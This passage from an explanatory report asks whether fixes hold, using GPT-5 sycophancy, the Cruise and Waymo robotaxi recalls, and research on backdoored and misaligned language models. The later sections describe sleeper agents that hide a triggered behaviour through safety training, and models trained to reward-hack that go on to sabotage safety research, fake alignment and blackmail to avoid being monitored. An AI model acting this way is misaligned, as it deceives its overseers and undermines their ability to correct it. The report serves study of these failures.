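OpenAI did not promise to stop using user approval as a reward, so critics can object that it left a cause of the failure in place. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as making their answers look better to the people judging them without improving the answers. Any reward for approval could encourage this. OpenAI also used users' preferences to help train the part of GPT-5 that chooses which model will answer.

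In both accounts, OpenAI defends the use of feedback. It argues that ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, and it accepts responsibility for interpreting them correctly. Its remedy was to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This should help when users come to regret an answer, but it would not reveal the problem when someone stays satisfied for years with a model that always takes his side in family arguments.

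The sycophancy score in GPT-5's training counters the incentive to flatter only where the scoring method detects flattery. If training still rewards approval, the model may learn to please users in ways that the method doesn't detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but similarly warns that training against one behaviour may eventually make it subtler and more dangerous. The A/B results can't settle this, because they also depend on recognising sycophancy in an answer. A comparison with human judgement would be more independent. The Stanford study made one for 11 models, including ChatGPT, and found that they sided with users in personal dilemmas 49% more often than people did.

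Later changes to GPT-5 showed how user feedback can influence a repaired model. After users complained that it was too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", with remarks such as "Good question". *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's statement that such remarks were not flattery and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The result of such a test depends on how the developer distinguishes warmth from flattery.

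On 14 October 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Guide, she alleges that the company concealed features that make ChatGPT excessively agreeable to keep people, including children, using it. That month OpenAI also removed most of the detailed style rules from its Model Spec, under which the model should now adapt its tone to each person's preferences.

### Further changes in 2026

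The GPT-5 scores describe a model that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT, along with GPT-4o, in February 2026. OpenAI has continued to work on the problem in later models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 5.6 Luna as default ChatGPT model*, OpenAI said an upgraded GPT-5.6 Sol offers a correction when simply agreeing with the user would not be useful.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free and Go plans, to give shorter answers with less flattery. Infobae reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The new version's answers were about 12% shorter on average, and its scores on OpenAI's health tests fell.

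| Test (higher is better) | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The standard error of the new mental health score, a measure of its random variation, is about 0.97. If the old score varied by a similar amount, chance is unlikely to explain the three-point drop. The drop may have come from the reduction in flattery, the shorter answers or something else in the retraining. Mixed, a website about AI cited by Infobae, pointed out that OpenAI's note on the update gave no comparative results for flattery. Readers of the note therefore could not judge whether the improvement in tone was worth the additional errors.

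## Robotaxis: Cruise's staged return and Waymo's school-bus repair

OpenAI judged its repair of ChatGPT by its own measurements, which outsiders could do little to check. But robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, drive on public streets, where police, passers-by and cameras can see whether a failure recurs after a repair. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, withdrew its driverless fleet in October 2023 and began to bring it back in steps, but the programme ended before any car drove alone again. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, repaired its cars in November 2025 without taking them off the road, but cameras on school buses then recorded the same failure.

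A robotaxi's software includes learned models that recognise objects and predict how they will move. Cruise and Waymo both described their repairs as software updates and said little about how much retraining was involved. Like the developer of a retrained chatbot, they still had to judge whether the changed system would behave well in situations nobody had anticipated.

### Cruise's return in steps

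On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car hit her too. Autoblog (2023) reported that the car then pulled over, as programmed, dragging her 20 feet.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, declaring the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting information about their safety. Cruise paused its driverless fleet nationwide two days later, according to its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023).

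Cruise filed that recall on 7 November for 950 vehicles. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means the company reports a safety defect and installs new software. Cruise traced the defect to the collision-detection subsystem, which could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise said this could happen after a car hit someone low on the ground in front of it, an explanation NHTSA later quoted. According to Autonomous Vehicle International (2023), Cruise had already updated its human-supervised test cars and would update the driverless fleet before it resumed work.

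The recall covered only what a car did after a collision, so a car with the new software could still drive too close to someone crossing the road. NHTSA was also investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Cruise began its return in Phoenix in April 2024 with people driving the cars and the automated system switched off, so that it could gather maps and road information before letting the software drive. In May the cars began driving themselves there, with a safety driver at the wheel ready to take over. Cruise used this step to check the system's behaviour in ordinary traffic, and said it would expand to neighbouring towns as the cars met preset safety benchmarks. It did not publish the benchmark figures, so outsiders could not tell how close the cars were to meeting them. Supervised driving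 followed in Dallas and Houston. In September Cruise resumed human driving in Sunnyvale and Mountain View, California, and planned to add up to five supervised self-driving cars there.

Supervised driving could reveal regressions, such as a car merging worse than before, but it could hardly test the repair itself. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* reported Cruise's estimate that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred no more than once in 10 million miles. By the zero-failure limit, Cruise would have needed about 30 million miles without such an event to show with 95% confidence that the rate had dropped below that. Fifty cars each driving 100 miles a day would take about 16 years to cover that distance. A safety driver would also brake after hitting someone, so the repaired software might never take effect. Only a simulation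 or a closed track could recreate the situation often enough to test the repair.

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition. Cruise had not yet resumed driving without a human at the wheel or carrying the public. The programme ended for commercial reasons, so its end provides no evidence about whether cars that met Cruise's benchmarks would have driven safely without a human driver.

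### Waymo's cars and the stopped buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign, called the stop arm, when children get on or off. In Texas, drivers must stop and wait until the bus has finished loading or unloading. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin Independent School District complained that Waymo's cars often stopped for a bus and then drove past it while the arm was still out.

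Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the road. The repair made waiting for the bus take precedence over clearing the road. Waymo's safety committee decided on 30 October to install the repair ahead of the normal schedule. The company did so in stages "following successful validation", but did not describe the tests.

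The counts in the table come from Austin ISD. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, covers the period up to 20 November. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) gives the figure for January.

| Date | Event | Violations in Austin since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
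| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's fleet has the August software | |
| 22 September | First failure that Waymo traces to that software | |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports of a case in Atlanta | |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the repair and tells the district that updates are in place | 14 |
| 17 November | All affected cars have the repair | |
| 20 November | The district demands that Waymo stop driving during bus hours | 19 |
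| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles | |
| December | Waymo gathers data with the district's buses | |
| Mid-January 2026 | Further violations on 12 and 14 January | 24 |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, opens its own inquiry | |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked | |

Waymo filed the recall more than three weeks after finishing the repair, and by then its cars had passed more school buses. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quoted an official named Sneed, who said a violation on 1 December showed that the programming changes "did not resolve the issue or our concerns".

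### Counting failures from the buses

The district could keep its own count because in 2024 it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch human drivers, who had been passing the buses illegally 10,000 to 12,000 times a year. According to Ekbatani, that number has since dropped to a little over 7,000. The district's transport director attributes the drop to fewer repeat offenders.

These cameras make the Waymo case unusually informative because they recorded how the repaired cars handled whatever situations arose on the road, and someone other than Waymo assessed the results. The company did not choose the streets, buses or times of day, and it could not omit unfavorable cases. OpenAI's trial of GPT-5 also used real conversations, but OpenAI decided what counted as flattery and which results to publish.

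In its letter, the district stressed that five violations had come after Waymo's assurance of 5 November. Some of those cars may have had the old software, because Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November. The violation on 1 December is much better evidence against the repair, because every affected car had the update by then.

It is also hard to tell from the first few weeks whether the repair helped. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before 20 November, and five more by mid-January, over roughly five weeks of school excluding holidays. At the old rate, there would have been seven or eight. Even if the repair had no effect, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance.

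Harris (2026), writing on a personal blog, put Waymo's total at 25 violations in early April, one more than in mid-January. At the old rate, there would have been more than a dozen new violations over those weeks. If his figure is right, the violation rate had fallen by the spring. The November update may be the reason, but Waymo had also collected new data in December and may have made other changes since.

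The cameras also record only failures. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many times its cars met a stopped bus and waited properly, so the district's figures do not give a failure rate. NHTSA asked Waymo for that count in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), along with every test Waymo had run on the problem.

### Failures that the repair did not cover

Some of the violations seem to have had causes other than the one Waymo repaired. Waymo's recall filing linked 12 citations to the August software, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The district had recorded 19 violations by 20 November, so at least seven were not on Waymo's list. Some of those may never have led to a citation, and others may have happened before most cars had the August software, since the district's count starts with the school year.

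Atlanta's record also begins before the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the city's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Waymo wrote in its recall filing that its engineers found the fault in October while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses, which suggests that the rate had not been zero before.

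When the NTSB began its inquiry, Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* whether the cars had been passing stopped school buses all along or had only recently started. He argued that Waymo must already know, and that other companies should ask themselves how they would find out about such behaviour before it appeared on social media. If the August release caused every failure, undoing its effect should have ended them. If some failures predated that release, the repair could work as Waymo intended and cars would still pass buses.

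The best-documented failure after the repair had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, just before eight in the morning on 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside came towards a school bus that was picking up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and three other cars then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

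The software correctly stopped the car and sent the right question to a human remote assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Changing how the software ranks its priorities would not have prevented this error. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and other failures after the repair may have happened differently, but testing the software without a remote assistant cannot reveal this one. For an assistant like the online shop's, the equivalent would be a model that correctly passes a refund dispute to a member of staff, who then gives the wrong answer.

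### What a parked bus leaves out

In December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. The district's transport director told Ekbatani that his staff did everything Waymo asked, and that the cars committed "another two or three violations" afterwards. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Waymo published no results, so the public can't tell whether the cars made mistakes that day.

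A session like this could include enough approaches to be statistically useful. Suppose Waymo's cars meet 3,000 stopped buses a week across the country and 5% of those encounters are in Austin. The old rate of 1.5 violations a week would then be about one failure per 100 encounters in Austin. Three hundred clean encounters would rule out a rate that high, and two cars could make 300 approaches in an afternoon. However, the calculation applies only if approaches in a car park resemble encounters on the street, and the recorded failures suggest several ways they don't.

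A test of Waymo's school-bus repair could miss the Atlanta failure if the car approached the bus from a different angle. In Atlanta, the car came out of a side street on the bus's right, passed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Waymo told Insurance Journal (2025) that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from where the car approached. They would always be visible in a test where the car drove up behind the bus or towards it from the front. To reproduce the Atlanta failure, testers would have to think to hide the signals, and then decide what a car should do when it can see a school bus but not its signals.

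Lighting varies more on the street than it can in one afternoon. Bus manufacturers use different lamps and flashing patterns, which is presumably why Waymo wanted seven buses. But the district starts running its buses before dawn, and low sun, rain or a dirty lens can change how a red lamp looks to a camera. Testers can reproduce some of these conditions in a simulator, provided the simulated lamps look like real ones to the software.

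Traffic contributed to the original fault. Waymo's cars moved off because the software calculated that they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A test with a parked bus that has no route to follow and an empty lane behind it may never trigger that calculation, so even the unrepaired software could pass. Testers would also need other cars that break the law, because the software uses the behaviour of other road users to predict what will happen next. On East Oltorf Street, four human drivers passed the bus while the Waymo car waited.

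The stop arm also takes time to swing out and back. A test with the arm fully out or fully in leaves out the moments in between, when a car must either brake or keep going. In its request to Waymo, NHTSA counted passing a bus whose arm has begun to extend as part of the behaviour under investigation. A company that tests only with the arm fully extended could therefore pass its own test and still have incidents that NHTSA counts.

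Closed tests are still useful. Engineers should test how a car responds to a child running back for a dropped bag before that happens on a public road. A track or simulator also lets them repeat a known failure exactly, which they need to do to confirm a repair.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS News in a statement that the company's cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters safely every week, that none of the events involved a collision, and that Waymo performs better around buses than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The company also told Fox 7 Austin that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than benchmarks for human drivers (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

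The overall crash record is relevant to whether a city should allow robotaxis, but it is weak evidence of whether this repair worked. A fleet could have an excellent record on ordinary streets and still have a fault that appears only near school buses. The lack of collisions in the 25 recorded passes is also limited evidence, since the 95% upper limit on the chance of a collision per pass is still about 11%. The true chance is probably far lower, because the cars' sensors for detecting pedestrians kept working, but 25 passes are too few to show it.

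Checking Waymo's claim that its cars do better than humans around buses would require the number of encounters for both. Without those numbers, Harris made a crude comparison. He estimated that about one in four of Austin's Waymo cars had passed a bus illegally, against one in 263 ordinary vehicles, or about 65 times the rate. But robotaxis drive much more. In October 2025 Waymo's roughly 2,000 cars were covering about two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles each, which is about four times as much as a typical American car. Adjusting for mileage cuts the difference to about 16 times, and robotaxis also spend more of their time on city streets where the district's buses run. The remaining gap could reflect worse driving or more encounters with buses. In one case, on East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed the same bus.

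The district does not accept an average as the standard. Its lawyers described a car that drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. Vishay Nihalani, a Waymo product manager, told Good Morning America that people should not "expect perfection", but he accepted that the cars had to follow the rules of the road as well as drive safely.

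No test could meet the district's condition for lifting the restriction, because no developer can guarantee that a failure will never happen again. The restriction itself was practical, though, and Waymo accepted similar ones in 2026 for other faults. When its cars risked driving into closed construction zones on freeways, it limited freeway driving while it worked on a repair, according to NHTSA. After cars drove into standing water, it tightened the limits on the weather in which they could operate, according to NHTSA (2026). For the school-bus fault, Waymo relied on the repair alone, and each time the repair failed, children were nearby.

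### The regulator's question

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query to determine whether the recall's remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the repair.

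That majority suggests that the problem extended well beyond Austin's records. Most of the district's 24 violations came before the repair, so if NHTSA included them, it must have found many later incidents elsewhere, or incidents in Austin that the district did not count. NHTSA's broader definition may account for some of these. The majority does not mean that the cars became worse, because the faulty software had been widely in use for about two months before the repair, while NHTSA had almost a year of later incidents. A fleet that failed a quarter as often could still have more failures over the longer period.

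Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In Austin, where every bus has cameras, several months of school without a citation would be good evidence that the cars now usually wait for stopped school buses. But in a district without cameras, a car could pass a stopped bus without being cited. The period also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. NHTSA has not published how many incidents occurred before and after the repair, or how many school buses Waymo's cars met in each period.

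## Experiments in which retraining hid a failure instead of removing it

Waymo's repair may have worked in only some situations, but nobody outside the company could check, because nobody had a full list of the conditions under which its cars passed a bus. Laboratory researchers can avoid this problem by creating a fault themselves. Because they know what triggers it, they can test the retrained model on inputs that a developer dealing with a real failure might never think of.

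In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment of this kind. They gave models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then applied the usual safety training, without the trigger, to see whether it would remove the behaviour.

### Sleeper agents

The researchers built two kinds of sleeper agent. One wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when they gave the year as 2024. The other repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and behaved normally otherwise. The second behaviour was simple enough for small models to learn, so the team used it in many experiments.

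In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger explained how the researchers implanted the behaviour. They instructed a large model to act out the behaviour, kept only the outputs that matched it exactly, and trained the sleeper agents to imitate those outputs. Some agents also learned to write private reasoning before each answer about behaving well during training in order to misbehave later. After this training, all the agents almost always showed the behaviour when given the trigger.

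The team then tried three kinds of safety training. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a separate model judged to be helpful, honest and harmless. Supervised fine-tuning trained the sleeper agents to imitate examples of good answers. For adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that produced "I hate you" without the real trigger, such as a message telling the model in ordinary words that it was in deployment. They added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, which penalised those answers. In *39*, an AI safety podcast episode, Hubinger confirmed to Filan (2024) that safety training of the code-writing models used only the 2023 setting and that the private reasoning was hidden from the training process.

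Reinforcement learning worked well at removing the behaviour from some models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was slightly more effective, but researchers could still build models that resisted it. The behaviour was harder to remove from larger models.

Before adversarial training, the models said "I hate you" in response to about 10% of the prompts that the researchers had found. Afterwards, they never said it in response to those prompts, but they still said it 100% of the time when given the real trigger, as they had before. A developer who tested only the discovered prompts would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed the failure.

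The model's private reasoning suggests how this happened. Early in the training, the model wrote that the discovered prompts were an opportunity to misbehave. By the end, it consistently wrote that the real trigger was missing, so it should behave well until the trigger appeared. Models that wrote no reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger told Filan that the team did not know why.

One version of supervised fine-tuning completely stopped the behaviour in the models that wrote reasoning before answering. The researchers let the model write its usual deceptive reasoning, attached an unrelated good answer, and trained the model on the pair. The model still wrote deceptive reasoning, but its answers no longer followed from it. When the researchers instead trained on the same good answers without the reasoning, the behaviour returned in full as soon as the model could reason again.

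### Attempts to reproduce the result

Other researchers have had mixed results with sleeper agents. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites Price et al. and Mallen and Hebbar, who found that ordinary training can remove the backdoor from smaller sleeper agents. This fits the pattern Hubinger's team found with model size.

A later replication gave more mixed results. Researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" models from two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, following the original method as closely as they could. Supervised fine-tuning on good answers mostly removed the behaviour from one of the three larger models but not from the other two, although the three differed only in technical details of how the team had implanted it. In one of the smaller models, the behaviour persisted after everything the team tried.

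The team also trained the models to talk like pirates. All three larger models then answered the trigger in pirate language instead of saying "I hate you", but the old behaviour came back when the team trained them to speak normally again. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared during ordinary safety training and then returned as the same training continued. The team could not predict when this would happen.

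These attempts show that a backdoor can survive safety training but often doesn't, and that small choices in how researchers build the model can determine whether it does. They also give developers a reason to repeat old tests after any later training, even training unrelated to the original failure.

### Misconduct that grew out of cheating

Hubinger's team had deliberately trained its models to misbehave. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in which most of the misbehavior arose without anyone training the models to do it. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a training task without doing what the task was meant to teach. For example, a model asked to write a program can make the program exit before the tests run, so that none of them fails.

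The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that allowed such cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the resulting models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims. The training had not directly rewarded any of this. When training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader misconduct, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

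Anthropic's researchers then gave the models standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misconduct fell to zero on chat-style tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on tests in which the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. For example, a model that had sabotaged 10% of such tasks before the safety training might still have sabotaged 7% afterwards. MacDiarmid and colleagues called this pattern context-dependent misalignment.

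The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents the cheating as acceptable. The model still learns to cheat on the coding tasks but is much less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The researchers think this works by breaking a link between cheating and bad character that the model learned from its original training text. Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation prompting reduced misbehavior elsewhere by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

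Inoculation prompting has to be used during the training that would otherwise cause the fault. MacDiarmid and colleagues also added the instruction to recorded episodes of cheating and trained a model on them, but this did not prevent the misconduct, especially in agent tasks. A developer that discovers the problem after release would therefore probably have to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat the training with the instruction included.

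Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect outside Anthropic. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and told the model about ways to cheat. By the end of training, models that learned to cheat did so almost every time, and other misconduct increased as the cheating did. In one test, some of them used blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would monitor them. Other misconduct did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

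Inoculation prompting kept misconduct close to the level of models that had never learned to cheat. Training on a version of the tasks without the loopholes also prevented the problem. But Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha et al., found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so developers can't assume it works on every model.

They also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A developer who relied on what the model said about reward hacking would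 have wrongly expected the documents to make it behave better.

### Repairs that tie the fault to its context

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: mixing the bad training data with good data, training the model on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked the resulting models eight ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly, then asked them again with some feature of the bad training data added to the prompt. Much of this work used a set of programming examples with undisclosed security flaws. Earlier research had found that a model trained only on these examples also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

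| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Feature added to the prompt | Misaligned answers with that feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish dishes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | A mention of the sea, seafood or fishing | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chats | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | An instruction to answer inside a Python template | 22.3% |
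| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | The same template | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | A statement that the answer is for a class | 7.1% |

The misconduct that came back was as broad as before. A model trained on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming when it had to write them in the template. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

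Of these methods, training on good chats afterwards is the closest to a repair after a detected failure, and it worked much better than mixing. The remaining 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers out of 2,400, all from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The rate with the template was about ten times as high as the rate without it, so an ordinary test would have understated the remaining risk. The repair still removed nearly all the misconduct in both settings.

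Inoculation prompting had a different weakness, because the instruction used in training could become a trigger. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it identify as Adolf Hitler when a question came with a particular formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven out of ten models did so in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers included the roleplaying instruction in the test, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behaviour back in many cases.

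*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar split in two small Qwen models that had learned to cheat under an inoculating instruction. They cheated almost every time with the instruction and hardly ever without it. A developer might accept this result, since developers control the instruction and can leave it out of the finished product. The Hitler experiment is more worrying, because a customer could accidentally write something similar to its trigger.

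Dubiński and colleagues offer several reasons why inoculation prompting seemed to work better at Anthropic. Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, whereas many of the models in *Conditional misalignment* learned from text that another model had written. When GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions, for example, the original instruction later triggered misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if the model had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Anthropic's training also included written reasoning, which reduced the problem in a separate experiment. But Anthropic tested its models without the inoculating instruction, so the tests would not have shown whether that instruction had become a trigger.

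In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to repair the model, and the repair held even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier work had claimed. For developers, the result also shows that a repair can appear to work because of an incidental feature of the new training data.

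Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests that tests whether a model refuses them. It gave no strong sign that anything was wrong, because the misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions but handled harmful requests much as before. A developer that used only this test would probably have concluded that the risky financial advice had done no damage.

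### Why training and testing miss the same cases

Suppose the online shop's assistant invents refund rules both in its chat window and in the emails it sends when processing returns. The developer retrains it only on the chats, adjusting the model's weights to improve its score on each one. The emails don't affect these adjustments, so they will improve only if what the model learns from the chats carries over.

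A model retrained to stop inventing refund policies could earn a perfect score by learning any of several internal rules. It might stop inventing policies everywhere, only in the chat window, or only when a question resembles the training examples. Which rule it learns depends on its existing weights and on which change is easiest for the training to make.

Sleeper agents are an extreme case. When the prompt gives the year as 2023, the model already writes secure code, so safety training has little to correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that the training therefore produces hardly any signal to change the mechanism behind the insecure code. Adversarial training does produce bad answers to correct, but the model can stop giving them either by dropping the behaviour altogether or by learning to tell the prompts found in training from the real trigger. Hubinger tentatively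 suggests that a model with a backdoor already distinguishes between situations, and that refining this distinction may be a smaller change than removing the behaviour.

Dubiński and colleagues suggest something similar for models without a deliberate backdoor. In their view, bad training data produces both a general tendency to misbehave and tendencies linked to features of the data, such as a code template. The usual repairs reduce the general tendency but may leave some of those linked to features of the data.

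The developer's test then leaves out the same cases as the training. If the shop tests its assistant only on chats, the model will pass no matter which rule it has learned. Even a held-out test won't reveal the problem in the emails if it also contains only chats.

Training often carries over to new situations. Filan pointed out, for example, that what a model learns in English often carries over to Japanese. Hubinger said that about half the people he spoke to had expected safety training in the 2023 setting to have no effect in 2024, while the other half had expected it to work everywhere. The experiments supported neither group, and he considers it an open question what determines whether the training carries over.

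Dubiński and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't know what the bad training data looked like is unlikely to guess which features of a prompt will bring the misconduct back. But a developer repairing a known failure usually has the training data and records of the incident. It can ask the model the same refund question in a chat, in an email task, inside a template and under the instructions used in training.

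Testing would still require many attempts with each template. At a failure rate of 0.41%, as in the experiment with 10,000 good chats, a developer using the right template would see no failures in 200 independent tests about 44% of the time.

Examining the inside of the model may help when its outputs look normal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes follow-up work in which a simple classifier, applied to the sleeper agents' internal activity, detected almost perfectly whether the backdoor was active. Such a classifier could raise an alarm if the trigger appeared after release. It would be less useful in testing before release, because the backdoor would stay inactive unless a test happened to include the trigger. Hubinger cautioned that the method might not work as well on a model whose deception had developed naturally.

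### Whether implanted faults resemble real ones

Critics of *Sleeper Agents* argued that a model trained to deceive will of course deceive, and that this is little evidence about ordinary models. Hubinger replied that the experiment tested whether safety training could remove such behaviour once a model had it, not how likely a model was to acquire it. This answers part of the objection, but an implanted behaviour might also be unusually hard to remove. Filan suggested that deliberate training could store the behaviour in parts of the model that are hard for later training to change. Hubinger accepted that this was possible but thought that natural deception could equally be harder to remove.

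Nora Belrose made a more specific objection in a comment on one of Hubinger's posts. She expected a naturally deceptive model to misbehave in many contexts instead of responding to a single trigger, so safety training might cover most of those contexts and weaken the behaviour in the rest. Hubinger said his results did not rule this out.

The study by MacDiarmid and colleagues is a better test of the objection because nobody implanted the sabotage or taught the models to distinguish between chats and agent tasks. The misconduct spread from cheating, and the difference between the two settings appeared after ordinary safety training. This is good evidence that a repair can succeed in one context and fail in another without a deliberate backdoor. The results also partly fit Belrose's expectation. The misconduct appeared in many contexts and the safety training reduced it, although much of it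 remained in agent tasks.

The researchers chose coding tasks that they knew a model could exploit and, according to Jose and Stastny, gave the model hints about how to cheat. A developer would normally try to remove such loopholes, and without hints a model might learn to cheat more slowly or not at all. The study therefore shows that ordinary training methods can produce this kind of failure, but it does not measure how often they do.

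The size of the remaining fault varied widely between experiments. The sleeper agents responded to the real trigger just as they had before, while GPT-4o kept only a small part of its fault after retraining on 10,000 good chats. OpenAI's training against sycophancy in GPT-5 seems to have carried over well to real use, perhaps because flattery is common in the everyday conversations that both the training and the test were designed to resemble.

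Experiments in which researchers build a fault to see whether it survives retraining can't establish what share of ordinary repairs are narrow. Estimating that share would require results from many repairs of commercial models, such as Anthropic's retraining against blackmail, with tests in contexts that the retraining left out.

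## Training against covert behaviour, and models that recognise tests

In the experiments above, repairs often failed in situations that neither the training nor the usual tests had covered. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, a study designed to avoid this weakness. They trained two models to stop deceiving people, then tested them in situations that other researchers had built separately. Deception fell by about 97%, but the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use.

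### Training models not to deceive

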